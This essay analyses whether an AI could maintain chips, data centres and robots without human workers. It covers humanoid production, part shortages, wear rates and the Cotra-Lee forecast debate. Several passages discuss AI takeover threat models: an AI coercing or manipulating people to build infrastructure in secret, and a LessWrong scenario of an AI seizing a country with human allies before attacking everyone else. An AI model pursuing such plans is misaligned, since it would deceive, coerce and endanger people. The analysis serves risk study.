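Robots that cleaned chip machines, rebuilt pumps and drove mine trucks would wear out too. An AI without human workers would therefore need factories that make robots, and other factories that make the robots' motors, gears and sensors.

### Robots made so far

Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), an Epoch AI report. Output has grown quickly since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

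Other counts for the first half of the year vary. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives nearly 25,000. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a figure from the head of a Chinese industry body of more than 40,000 from China alone. Some counts probably include machines that others leave out, such as robots on wheels or small models for schools and shows.

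Most of these robots don't do work that AI hardware depends on. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of the shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research, and another 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total, some of them only on trial. DIGITIMES reports that the growth since then has come mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places. TechNode says that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, but "commercial" could include robots that greet shoppers.

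Factories have far more industrial robots. The international robotics trade federation, IFR (2026), counted 5 million in operation in 2025, with over 600,000 installed that year. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. These machines already do useful work, but a robot arm bolted to a factory floor can't move to a broken pump.

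Announced capacity is a poor guide to how many humanoids companies will build. Agility's factory has a stated target of 10,000 a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes 150 to 500. The Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped over 5,000 in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune (2026). IDC (2026) expected several leading makers to have capacity for tens of thousands a year by the end of 2026.

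### Inside a humanoid

The most expensive parts of a humanoid are its actuators, the units that move its joints. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts them at 40% to 60% of the cost of parts, compared with 10% to 20% for sensors, 10% to 15% for computing and 5% to 10% for batteries. The parts for one robot cost between $30,000 and $150,000.

An actuator usually contains a motor, a position sensor and a reducer. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque (twisting force), so the reducer uses gears to lower the speed and raise the torque. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor that turns 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute with nearly 100 times the torque. Some joints instead use a roller screw, which converts the motor's rotation into a straight push.

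To find out which parts would run out first, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one humanoid needs. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers give the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four needed per humanoid. The real limits are lower, because other machines need these parts too.

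The table combines those limits with McKinsey's account of the supply chain. The automation entries are approximate because few suppliers publish how many people they employ per part.

| Part | Where companies make it | How automated production is | What limits supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | China, Japan and Europe | High, because electric cars use similar motors | Little, with enough servo motors for about 4.5 million humanoids a year |
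| Reducers | Mostly Japan and China | Medium: machine tools cut the gears, but people set up the tools and check the results | Precision tools and slow testing (500,000 humanoids a year) |
| Roller screws | Europe and Asia | Medium: grinding is slow and precise | Few suppliers (1.5 million humanoids a year) |
| Bearings | Japan, Europe and China | High | Little, for standard sizes |
| Magnets | China, which has about 90% of processing capacity | Medium | Rare-earth refining and export licenses |
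| Batteries | China, South Korea and Japan | High | Little |
| Hands | Mostly the robot makers' own workshops | Low: people fit many tiny parts | No standard design, and few suppliers of small enough gears |
| Force and touch sensors | The United States, Europe and Asia | Low: people calibrate many of them | Calibration equipment (torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year) |
| Chips | Mostly Taiwan and South Korea | High, except for maintenance | Fab capacity |

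Dexterous hands make the shortage of gears worse. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its hands, according to McKinsey, so nearly two-thirds are in the hands. Denain and Rivière expect that if other companies follow Tesla, each robot will need at least three times as many gear reducers as they estimated. They point out that robots have done some precise work with simple grippers. But an AI might still need robots with dexterous hands to screw fittings together.

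Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Their tolerances are in micrometers instead of nanometers, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think that on current plans, output could double by 2028 and double again by 2030, or it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand for robots surged.

Assembling humanoid robots takes little labor. To make 10 million a year, companies would need factories with a combined size about 20 times that of Tesla's Texas plant, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Even with 120,000 workers, each would finish about 83 robots a year, or one for roughly every 24 hours of work. Most of the labor goes into mining, refining and making parts.

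Denain and Rivière assume that people run all these factories. Without people, even a mass-produced part could become scarce if robots couldn't repair the machines that make it.

### How long joints and hands last

In their debate, Lee worried about a hypothetical robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. There is little public data on how quickly robot parts wear out, but the hands of XPENG's humanoid wore out in a month.

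Gear makers' ratings give some idea of how long a robot's joints could last. Strain-wave reducers, the compact gears in many wrists and elbows, typically have a rated life of 7,000 to 10,000 hours, by which point the maker expects 10% to have failed. A humanoid might have 12 of them, and if they failed independently, the chance that all 12 reached their rated life would be 28% (0.9 to the 12th power). A robot working nonstop would reach 7,000 hours in under ten months.

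Lighter loads help a lot, because the life of these gears depends on the cube of the torque:

life = rated life × (rated torque ÷ actual torque)³

A reducer lasts eight times as long at half its rated torque as it does at the full rating, and about half as long at 25% above it. An AI could therefore make its robots last longer by having them lift lighter loads, though each job might then need more robots.

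Hands probably matter most. If an AI had 30 million two-handed robots and each hand lasted a month, it would need 720 million new hands a year. At 25 actuators per hand, as in Optimus, that is 18 billion actuators. If each hand lasted three years, it would need 20 million hands a year. Robots could use cheap grippers for most jobs and save their best hands for connectors and screws, but somebody would still have to make those hands.

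### How long it would take to build 30 million

The number of robots an AI would need is very uncertain, so 30 million is only an example, roughly in line with Lee's guess that an AI civilization would depend on tens of millions of people. Suppose factories build 50,000 useful robots in the first year and double their output every year. After t years, the total they have built is:

total built = 50,000 × (2^t − 1)

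This reaches 30 million after about 9.2 years. Some of the robots will have worn out by then. If each lasts three years, only those from the last three years still work:

working robots = total built after t years − total built after (t − 3) years

That reaches 30 million after about 9.4 years. The delay is short because most of the robots are new when their numbers grow quickly. But to keep 30 million working, the factories would then have to build 10 million replacements every year.

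The table varies the assumptions. It uses a working year of 2,000 hours per person, and in the base case one robot does as much work as one person.

| What changes | Robots needed | Years to reach that number | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30 million | 9.4 | 10 million |
| First-year output is 10,000 | 30 million | 11.7 | 10 million |
| First-year output is 500,000 | 30 million | 6.1 | 10 million |
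| Output doubles every six months | 30 million | 5.4 | 10 million |
| Output doubles every two years | 30 million | 17.2 | 10 million |
| Robots work at half a person's speed | 60 million | 10.4 | 20 million |
| Robots work 6,000 hours a year and last one year | 10 million | 8.6 | 10 million |

Starting output matters much less than doubling time, because a tenfold increase in starting output saves only about three and a third doublings.

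In the last row, the robots work three times as many hours as a person, so the AI needs only a third as many robots. But if wear depends on hours of use, they also wear out three times as fast, and the number of replacements stays the same. To reduce that number, the AI would need robots that last more hours or do more work per hour.

Humanoid shipments in 2026 will probably exceed 50,000, but only 18% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to factories and warehouses. If that share holds for the full year, the 10,000 row is closer to today's useful output. Better software could put some of the other robots to work, although many of them are small, built for shows and classrooms, and couldn't lift much.

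Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025. They don't trust that trend, because it began with very few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. The number of four-legged robots, which do more useful work, doubled every ten months.

Factories can expand production quickly when a government makes it a priority, as in wartime. American production of fighter planes was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War, and then rose to 2.8 times the previous year's output. But the American synthetic rubber industry, which started from almost nothing, took four years to build. New robot factories would also take time. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but similar projects outside China usually take two years or more.

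Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million. Without such a surge, growth could be much slower. IDC forecasts about 510,000 shipments in 2030. If shipments stayed at that rate and each robot lasted three years, the world would never have more than about 1.5 million working humanoids.

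Cotra and Lee partly agree about such calculations. Cotra asked whether people should extrapolate the trend once robots had good enough bodies and production was clearly doubling. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but said repairability doesn't follow a similar curve. Lee expects the move from a robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair to take 10 to 20 years. The base case reaches 100 million in about 11 years, near the fast end of that range.

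### Why 95% of the parts isn't enough

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, described how a factory on the moon could copy itself, starting from a 100-ton "seed" of machines. Mobile robots would dig up lunar soil and deliver it to a plant that separated it into useful materials. Other machines would turn those materials into parts, and robots would assemble the parts into a second factory, powered by sunlight. If every factory made one copy a year, there would be about 1,000 factories after ten years.

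The team's main concern was closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a system can make itself. They cited estimates that a lunar factory could reach 90% to 96%. Earth would send the rest, including electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. The team compared these parts to vitamins, which an animal needs only in small amounts but can't make itself.

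Closure multiplies outside supplies without replacing them. If a system makes a share c of each robot by weight, then each ton of outside parts is enough for this many tons of robots:

tons of robots = 1 ÷ (1 − c)

If outside parts make up 5% of a robot's weight, one ton of them is enough for 20 tons of robots. If they make up 1%, one ton is enough for 100 tons. But production stops completely when the outside parts run out, because a robot can't work without chips or bearings.

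A stockpile could postpone this. If three kilograms of each 60-kilogram robot, or 5%, came from outside, building 10 million replacements a year would take 30,000 tons of outside supplies annually. The AI could more easily stockpile the lightest parts. If the chips in each robot weighed 100 grams, ten years' supply for the whole fleet would weigh 10,000 tons and fit in a few large warehouses.

Besides making every kind of part, the system has to make enough of each one fast enough, according to the NASA study. A workshop that made perfect reducers but finished only ten a week couldn't supply even one humanoid a week. The system also has to reproduce its tools. Gear-cutting machines have their own bearings, motors and cutting edges, which come from other factories.

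Today's robot industry is far from building robots without people. Industrial arms do help build other robots, and both Tesla and Figure AI plan production lines that use robots, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. These lines would automate part of the assembly, which is already one of the stages that need the least labor.

### Could robots multiply by themselves?

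Once robots could make all their own parts and factories, they could multiply without people. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes this process in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, extremely small machines would build things from individual molecules.

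Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and their factories could double in number about once a year with today's physical technology and AI that could do all the thinking. For the tiny machines, they estimate a doubling time of days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set.

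A robot's cost gives a rough check on the one-year estimate. Suppose its parts cost $60,000 and every $25 of that pays for one hour of work somewhere in the supply chain. Making the parts then takes 2,400 hours of work. If robots worked as fast as people and lasted 6,000 hours, each could make the parts for 2.5 new robots before it wore out, and the fleet would spend 40% of its working hours replacing itself.

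At $150,000, the top of McKinsey's range, each robot would need its whole working life to make one replacement, and the fleet couldn't grow. At $20,000, replacement would take 13% of the fleet's time. A one-year doubling time therefore seems possible with cheap, durable robots, but less so with the expensive ones that have the best hands. The calculation leaves out the work of building new factories and looking after the data centers.

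Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots gain experience, much as factories have learned to make other products more cheaply. They think the number of robots would double one to five times for each doubling of the growth rate. Suppose doubling takes one year at first, and that this time halves after every n doublings. The total time for all future doublings would then be:

n + n/2 + n/4 + … = 2n years

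That is two years if n is 1 and ten years if n is 5. Something would have to stop the growth before then, since the formula leads to an infinite number of robots.

How much the robots' doubling time could shrink depends heavily on n. To go from yearly to roughly weekly doubling, the doubling time has to halve six times. If n is 1, the number of robots has to double six times, which turns a million robots into 64 million. If n is 5, it has to double 30 times, which turns a million into a thousand trillion. At 60 kilograms each, those robots would weigh dozens of times as much as everything people have ever built, so the AI would run out of materials long before it reached weekly doubling unless it had a much better technology or learned much faster.

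A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that superintelligent AI might need fewer doublings to learn the same amount, because past learning rates come from human engineers. Growth could then accelerate sooner. But if the AI just learned ten times as much from each robot, that would be like having ten times as many robots to learn from. This would bring faster growth forward once, and later improvements would still take as many doublings as before.

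Another commenter argued that the minimum doubling time is too short for a solar-powered factory, which must also make its own panels. A panel takes roughly 6 to 18 months to generate as much energy as its production used. If it takes 12 months, the energy supply could double only about every eight months (0.69 × 12), even if all the electricity went into making more panels. To double every week, the AI would need panels that generated that much energy in ten days, or another power source that it could build just as quickly.

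## Getting by with fewer people or simpler robots

The figure of 30 million robots is based on an AI replacing tens of millions of workers roughly one for one. The AI might need far fewer robots if people kept doing the hardest jobs, if somebody changed those jobs to suit machines, or if it got by with a much smaller economy than today's.

### How few people could keep AI running?

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people could die without affecting the AI, and track that number over time.

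Older estimates cover everything a modern civilization does. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who put the minimum population between 100 million and about a billion. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* (2025), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, estimated about 600 million. He started with 400 million Americans, then added 100 million people abroad to make US imports and another 100 million to supply those workers.

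Both estimates include children, retired people, farmers and doctors, so the workforce behind AI hardware could be much smaller. One of Stross's reasons, the need to keep training new experts, would also matter less to AI. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes his example of a specialty with only 500 experts, which has to train 20 new ones a year, plus future trainers. An AI that had learned the specialty could copy its knowledge to any number of robots, or explain each step to a nearby person.

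Lee doubts that the number of people could fall to thousands, because the work that robots can't do is spread over so many places. If robots did 99% of the work of 30 million people, the remaining 1% would be 300,000 full-time jobs. But a worker in Chile can't clear a jammed crusher in Australia, so the number of people also depends on how many sites there are and how long each can wait for help. The table assumes 100,000 sites, about the number of electrical substations in China alone, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

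| Human help at each site | People needed |
|---|---|
| One person on duty at all hours | 438,000 |
| One person on duty for eight hours every day | 146,000 |
| A crew of two that travels among 50 sites | 4,000 |

The last arrangement gives each site only 80 hours of human work a year, including travel. It could suit a solar farm or a gas turbine that needs an occasional overhaul, but not a smelter, where blockages have to be cleared promptly.

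Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is less worried about the last few tasks left to people. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This argument is more convincing for new factories, which companies can build near the workers, than for existing mines and power lines.

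Cotra cares about the number mainly because it affects how an AI could take over. An AI that needed ten million people would have to control or persuade a whole society, while one that needed only a few hundred could threaten them or recruit willing helpers. In Planned Obsolescence, she adds that an AI might manipulate or coerce people into building its infrastructure in secret. But a small workforce would also be a weakness, because if robots couldn't do a process, a few people could stop it by refusing to work.

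Many people might work for an AI if it paid them. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks such as deliveries. The site launched in February 2026 and had hundreds of thousands of people available by March. The tasks are mostly simple errands, but they show that an AI can get physical work done without deceiving or threatening people.

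Lee also pointed out that if an AI needed only a thousand robots, it could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Even if it replaced every one that broke, it would use 52,000 a year, close to the number manufacturers will probably ship in 2026. Durability would then matter much less, though the robots would still need to be able to do the work.

### People as hands

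One way to use fewer experts is to give ordinary workers cameras and earpieces and have an AI tell them what to do. Lee expects this to be possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people can. But Lee thinks a society that relied on this would still need tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse to live that way.

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement in a research cleanroom that uses some of the same processes as a chip factory. The worker wears goggles that send video to a group of AI agents. One agent plans the procedure, while others track which step the worker has reached and check for mistakes. The goggles display what to do next. The researchers also recorded experts at work, so the system could show novices how an expert does each step.

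Novices who had only the manual often failed to complete an eight-step etching procedure. Novices with the goggles were as productive as a typical experienced user, and they also coated a wafer with a film of the right thickness on their first attempt. In a separate test, the system recognized four kinds of serious error, such as opening the chamber too early, with an average accuracy of 96%.

This is encouraging for the idea that an AI could supply the expertise, but the novices were operating working machines. Repairing a broken machine is harder, and the AI would have no expert recording to draw on if nobody had seen the fault before.

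*New workers or new tasks*, published in May 2026, compared headsets with desktop instructions for 34 naval maintenance workers, who completed 3,128 small tasks. They worked faster with the headsets, and the inexperienced workers gained the most. The study recommends traditional written instructions for people who will later have to work without the technology. An AI could keep the guidance running permanently, but workers who relied on it might be unable to help if the data center or the network failed.

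*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from AI advice. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of difficult biology tasks. Half could use language models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The language models helped people get further through most of the procedures, but often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups considered YouTube the most helpful resource.

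Those models are more than a year old, and they received only the pictures that people chose to upload. The cleanroom goggles monitored the work continuously and came with instructions for the specific machines. That may explain much of the difference, although the biology tasks were also longer and harder.

Such equipment is harder to use in factories and power plants. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, lists noise, gloves, dust, heat, poor connections and outdated instructions among the conditions the glasses would have to handle. Alagusundaram (2026), in *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, attributes the failures less to the headsets than to the difficulty of recognizing each piece of equipment and linking it to its data. An AI that confused two identical pumps could tell a worker to open the one that was still running.

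Some skills also take practice, even with perfect instructions. An AI can tell someone where to weld and when to stop, but it can't give them a steady hand. It would therefore still need experienced welders and electricians, but could cut back more on engineers and specialists.

### Making the work easier for robots

Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Binder similarly points out that a robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill and pull its trigger, because an engineer can mount the drill on the robot's arm. Binder also notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

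Small changes in shape can make a large difference. Suppose a robot's aim is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of σ both vertically and horizontally. If a socket has a funnel-shaped opening with a radius of a, the chance that the plug lands inside it is:

chance of landing inside = 1 − e^(−a²/(2σ²))

With σ at 1 millimeter, a funnel with a radius of 1 millimeter catches the plug 39% of the time. A radius of 2 millimeters raises this to 86%, and 3 millimeters to 99%. The funnel then guides the plug into place, so the robot doesn't need a better camera or hand. But wider connectors take up more space, which is scarce on a switch with 96 transceivers.

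Modular parts also help. If a pump slides out as one unit, a robot can replace it without removing a worn seal. Somebody still has to rebuild the pump, but they can do it in a workshop, where fixed machines hold the parts in known positions. Buildings could have wider aisles, level floors and rails for robots, and leave out stairs and doors that only people need.

The hard part is changing everything that already exists. Suppose it takes eight hours to replace a hand-operated valve with a motorized one. If somebody has to turn the old valve once a month and each visit takes ten minutes, the new valve saves two hours a year and takes four years to make up the eight hours. If they turn it once every five years, it takes 240 years.

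Companies therefore have little reason to redesign the rarest jobs, which are often the hardest for robots. An AI preparing to do without people would have more reason to, because a single valve that no robot could turn might shut down a whole plant. It would have to find such valves in advance and either get people to replace them or build a robot that could turn them.

Redesign is much cheaper when equipment is due for replacement anyway. If all new equipment suited robots, a company that replaced its GPU servers every six years would have converted about five-sixths of them after five years, but only a seventh of its solar panels, which last about 35 years. Rapid growth would also help, because after an industry had doubled in size three times, at least seven-eighths of its equipment would be new. Old mines and power lines would be the hardest to convert, so an AI might abandon some of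 them instead.

### A smaller economy

An AI without people wouldn't need farms, clothes or hospitals, and could give up many other products too. This would leave fewer places where something could go wrong. In the earlier example, an AI had a 37% chance of being able to run all 1,000 irreplaceable sites. With only 100 sites, the chance would be 90%.

The AI could also make older kinds of chip, which don't need extreme-ultraviolet machines. If a simpler chip took 300 steps instead of 1,000, 90% of chips would survive even if each step ruined about one in 2,800, rather than one in 10,000. Older chips use much more electricity for the same amount of computing, so the AI would need more power plants or would have to think more slowly.

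*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI could survive destroying humanity only if it had infrastructure that works without people. According to the post, ordinary robots could provide this, so the AI would not necessarily need nanotechnology (microscopic machines that build things atom by atom and copy themselves), which some people assume is essential.

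In the post's scenario, an AI gains control of one country with the help of human allies and builds its robot industry there before attacking everyone else. Robots build more robots, and humanoids operate machinery designed for people. According to the post, chip fabs are the main difficulty, and the construction might take around a year. That seems too fast with today's methods, since TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three years even with expert help.

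According to the post, the robot industry would also need to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. Other countries would probably notice this growth and could attack before it was finished. An AI that needed only a few fabs, mines and power plants would have less to hide, but fewer backups if one flooded or burned down.

If people were already gone, an AI could start even smaller by salvaging what they had left behind. In the most extreme version, one robot survives, along with a server and some solar panels. It builds a crude second robot from car parts, and the two build more. But each generation might be clumsier than the last, and one bad fall could end the project. An AI that started with a thousand robots would have a much better chance, because the robots could repair one another.

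The robots could find motors, batteries and metal in abandoned cars, but they couldn't make new chips for a long time. How many robots the AI could run would therefore depend on how much computing each one needed:

number of robots = working GPUs ÷ GPUs per robot

With 10 million salvaged GPUs, an AI could run 10 million robots if each needed one GPU, but only 1,000 if each needed 10,000. A thousand robots would probably be too few to restart a fab and everything that supplies it.

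The requirement seems closer to the low end, judging by current robots. A smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 runs on the robot's own computer. Language models need more computing. The top model in Playground's comparison used $115 of computing for each difficult task it completed, in about half an hour. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, $115 pays for about 77 GPUs for that half hour. At that rate, 10 million GPUs could run about 130,000 robots, with none left for other work.

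A third estimate is for office work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that the company could run about 7 million digital workers, though the range is very wide. The estimate is based partly on how much text GPT-5 processes to complete software tasks. Robots may need more computing than that because they have to interpret images continuously and react quickly.

If the AI ran only a tenth of its salvaged GPUs at a time and each lasted six years, the supply could last up to 60 years, provided the spares didn't deteriorate in storage. The AI could use that time to learn how to make chips by a slower method, such as drawing the circuits with a beam of electrons. Machines that do this already exist but are far too slow for mass production, though an AI with no competitors might accept the slow pace.

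### Engineered organisms and microscopic machines

Cotra thinks an AI might become self-sufficient without first building a large robot workforce. A superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines AI systems eventually running inside machines like bacteria, which replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

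Living things are the best evidence that such machines are possible. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it doubled every hour and never ran out of food, its descendants would weigh a ton after 60 hours. No factory comes close to that rate of growth. Some organisms already do industrial work, such as the bacteria that mines use to dissolve copper from certain ores.

There is much less evidence that anyone could design organisms to do the rest of the work. In 2021, American researchers reported that clumps of frog cells could push loose cells together into new clumps, which then did the same. But the process needed a supply of loose frog cells and stopped after a few generations. Making more clumps of cells is also very different from making a computer or repairing a power line.

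Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some solution, but thinks developing it might take decades. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology. Lee compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere close to making one that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Lee sees the human hand, which heals when cut, as a similar challenge. Cotra is more optimistic and thinks biology's advantages suggest that an AI might skip conventional robots and build something closer to living things.

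The LessWrong post attributes much of the skepticism about AI risk to the low odds many people give both nanotechnology and superintelligence. Someone who gave each a 10% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of both at 1%. But a superintelligent AI would make nanotechnology more likely. If it raised the chance of nanotechnology to 50%, the chance of both would be 5%.

An AI with a good design would still need somebody to carry out the experiments. Most of the novices in the biology trial failed to complete the main tasks, with or without a language model, so an AI that took this route would probably depend on skilled people or much better laboratory robots until its machines could copy themselves.

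## Forecasts of when robots could replace the last workers

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee mean the same thing by self-sufficient AI, but their forecasts of when it will exist are decades apart. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says it might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She thinks AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. In a debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median forecast was fifty years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

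### Where the forecasts diverge

Different expectations about progress in general AI explain less of this gap than one might expect. Cotra pointed out in the debate that Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Lee objected that there wouldn't be enough robot bodies for it to use.

Forecasters now expect those mental abilities much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If these forecasts are right, Cotra's ten years would include about eight in which very capable AI could work on robots. But neither milestone requires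 AI to do any manual work.

Cotra thinks robots' software holds them back more than their bodies do, so better AI would make existing robots much more useful. She also expects companies to automate physical and office work at the same time. Lee thinks the bodies need a lot of work too. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. They also disagree about how quickly a good robot would spread, and about whether anyone would automate the last few percent of a job.

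### Delivery robots

Lee's pessimism comes partly from having covered robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University in Virginia, where small wheeled robots from Starship Technologies delivered lunch. Lee wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most people still never see one of its robots.

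Starship was preparing to test delivery robots in four cities in July 2016 (Addady, 2016). Ten years later, it had just over 3,000 robots and more than 10 million completed deliveries. Starship Technologies (2026) says its robots make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland, so they can become common where conditions suit them.

Money seems to have held delivery robots back more than technology. Starship served 67 American campuses but is leaving them because, with students away for part of the year, the robots had only about seven months of work. In Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), a Starship executive compares 15 deliveries a day all year with 12 or 13 a day for six or seven months. That is about 5,500 deliveries a year against roughly 2,500. The company says each grocery delivery costs $3 to $4 less than one by courier, so a robot working all year saves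 about $16,000 to $22,000, before any costs the company left out.

An AI company has much more to gain from a good repair robot. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, stopping a cluster of 100,000 GPUs for an hour wastes $300,000. Starship's experience is therefore a poor guide to how quickly robots would spread in data centers, though it may be a better guide for a small quarry or a rural power line, where a robot might save only part of one person's wages.

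### Self-driving cars

Lee's other example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Google began the project in 2009. In 2015, one of its cars drove a blind man around Austin, Texas, with nobody else inside, and in October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix. It now has about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

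DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and has borrowed $5 billion, partly to pay for them. That would mean doubling the fleet about every six months. Demand has grown more slowly. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the company's rides in California rose by 50% in the year to September, which is a doubling about every 20 months. Starting from 4,000 cars, Waymo would reach a million in about four years at the faster rate and in nearly 14 at the slower one. The growth from the ride in Austin to a million cars would then take 15 to 25 years.

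This fits Lee's estimate that robots will need 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to mass use, although Lee was thinking of at least 100 million robots. Lee also recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. That improvement means cutting the error rate by a factor of 100, so:

time needed = time to halve the error rate × log₂(100)

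Reducing errors a hundredfold takes about 6.6 halvings, or 3.3 years if errors halve every six months and 13 years if they halve every two years. Those two rates are hard to tell apart early in a technology's development.

Robots that maintain AI hardware could spread faster or slower than driverless taxis have. Waymo needed years of testing and permission from regulators because a taxi's mistakes can kill people. A robot in an empty data hall mostly endangers equipment, so it could be deployed sooner. Waymo also did much of its work before today's language models existed. But repair robots could spread more slowly because nobody makes reliable humanoids by the million, as car factories already did with cars, and because a repair robot has to do many more kinds of work than a taxi.

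### Does adoption follow capability?

Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that the industry likes new technology and isn't a heavily regulated consumer business. By then it would already use earlier AI systems throughout, so it could switch to new ones quickly. If a supplier automated too slowly, an AI company could take over its work.

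Mining is a useful test of how quickly robots are adopted because mines have used driverless trucks commercially since 2008. Only about 4% of mines' trucks, surface drills and underground loaders are autonomous, so adoption has taken far longer than two years. But the number of autonomous haul trucks in China has recently doubled about every nine months. Adoption can be fast once costs, suppliers and government policy favor it, but those conditions may take a long time to develop.

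Chip makers' plans fit Cotra's view better. Samsung, for example, has allowed only about a year between evaluating robots and using them in its fabs. A two-year delay is therefore plausible for data centers and new fabs, whose owners have plenty of money and a strong reason to hurry. It seems too short for the thousands of mines, chemical plants and small workshops further up the supply chain. An AI company could buy some of them, but it would still have to refit each one.

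### The last 1% of a job

Lee expects most companies to use specialized robots for 95% to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. The person might carry parts to a robot arm, unload a self-driving truck or fix whatever breaks. Companies would then expand by adding both robots and people.

Waymo's service still relies on people. Between July and September, its remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, which is about once every 49 seconds, or roughly four times per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for help grew as fast as the driving. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) calls the rate of human intervention the key measure of whether self-driving cars will succeed. Better AI could probably replace the remote helpers, who mostly give advice, but not the people who clean the cars and change their tires.

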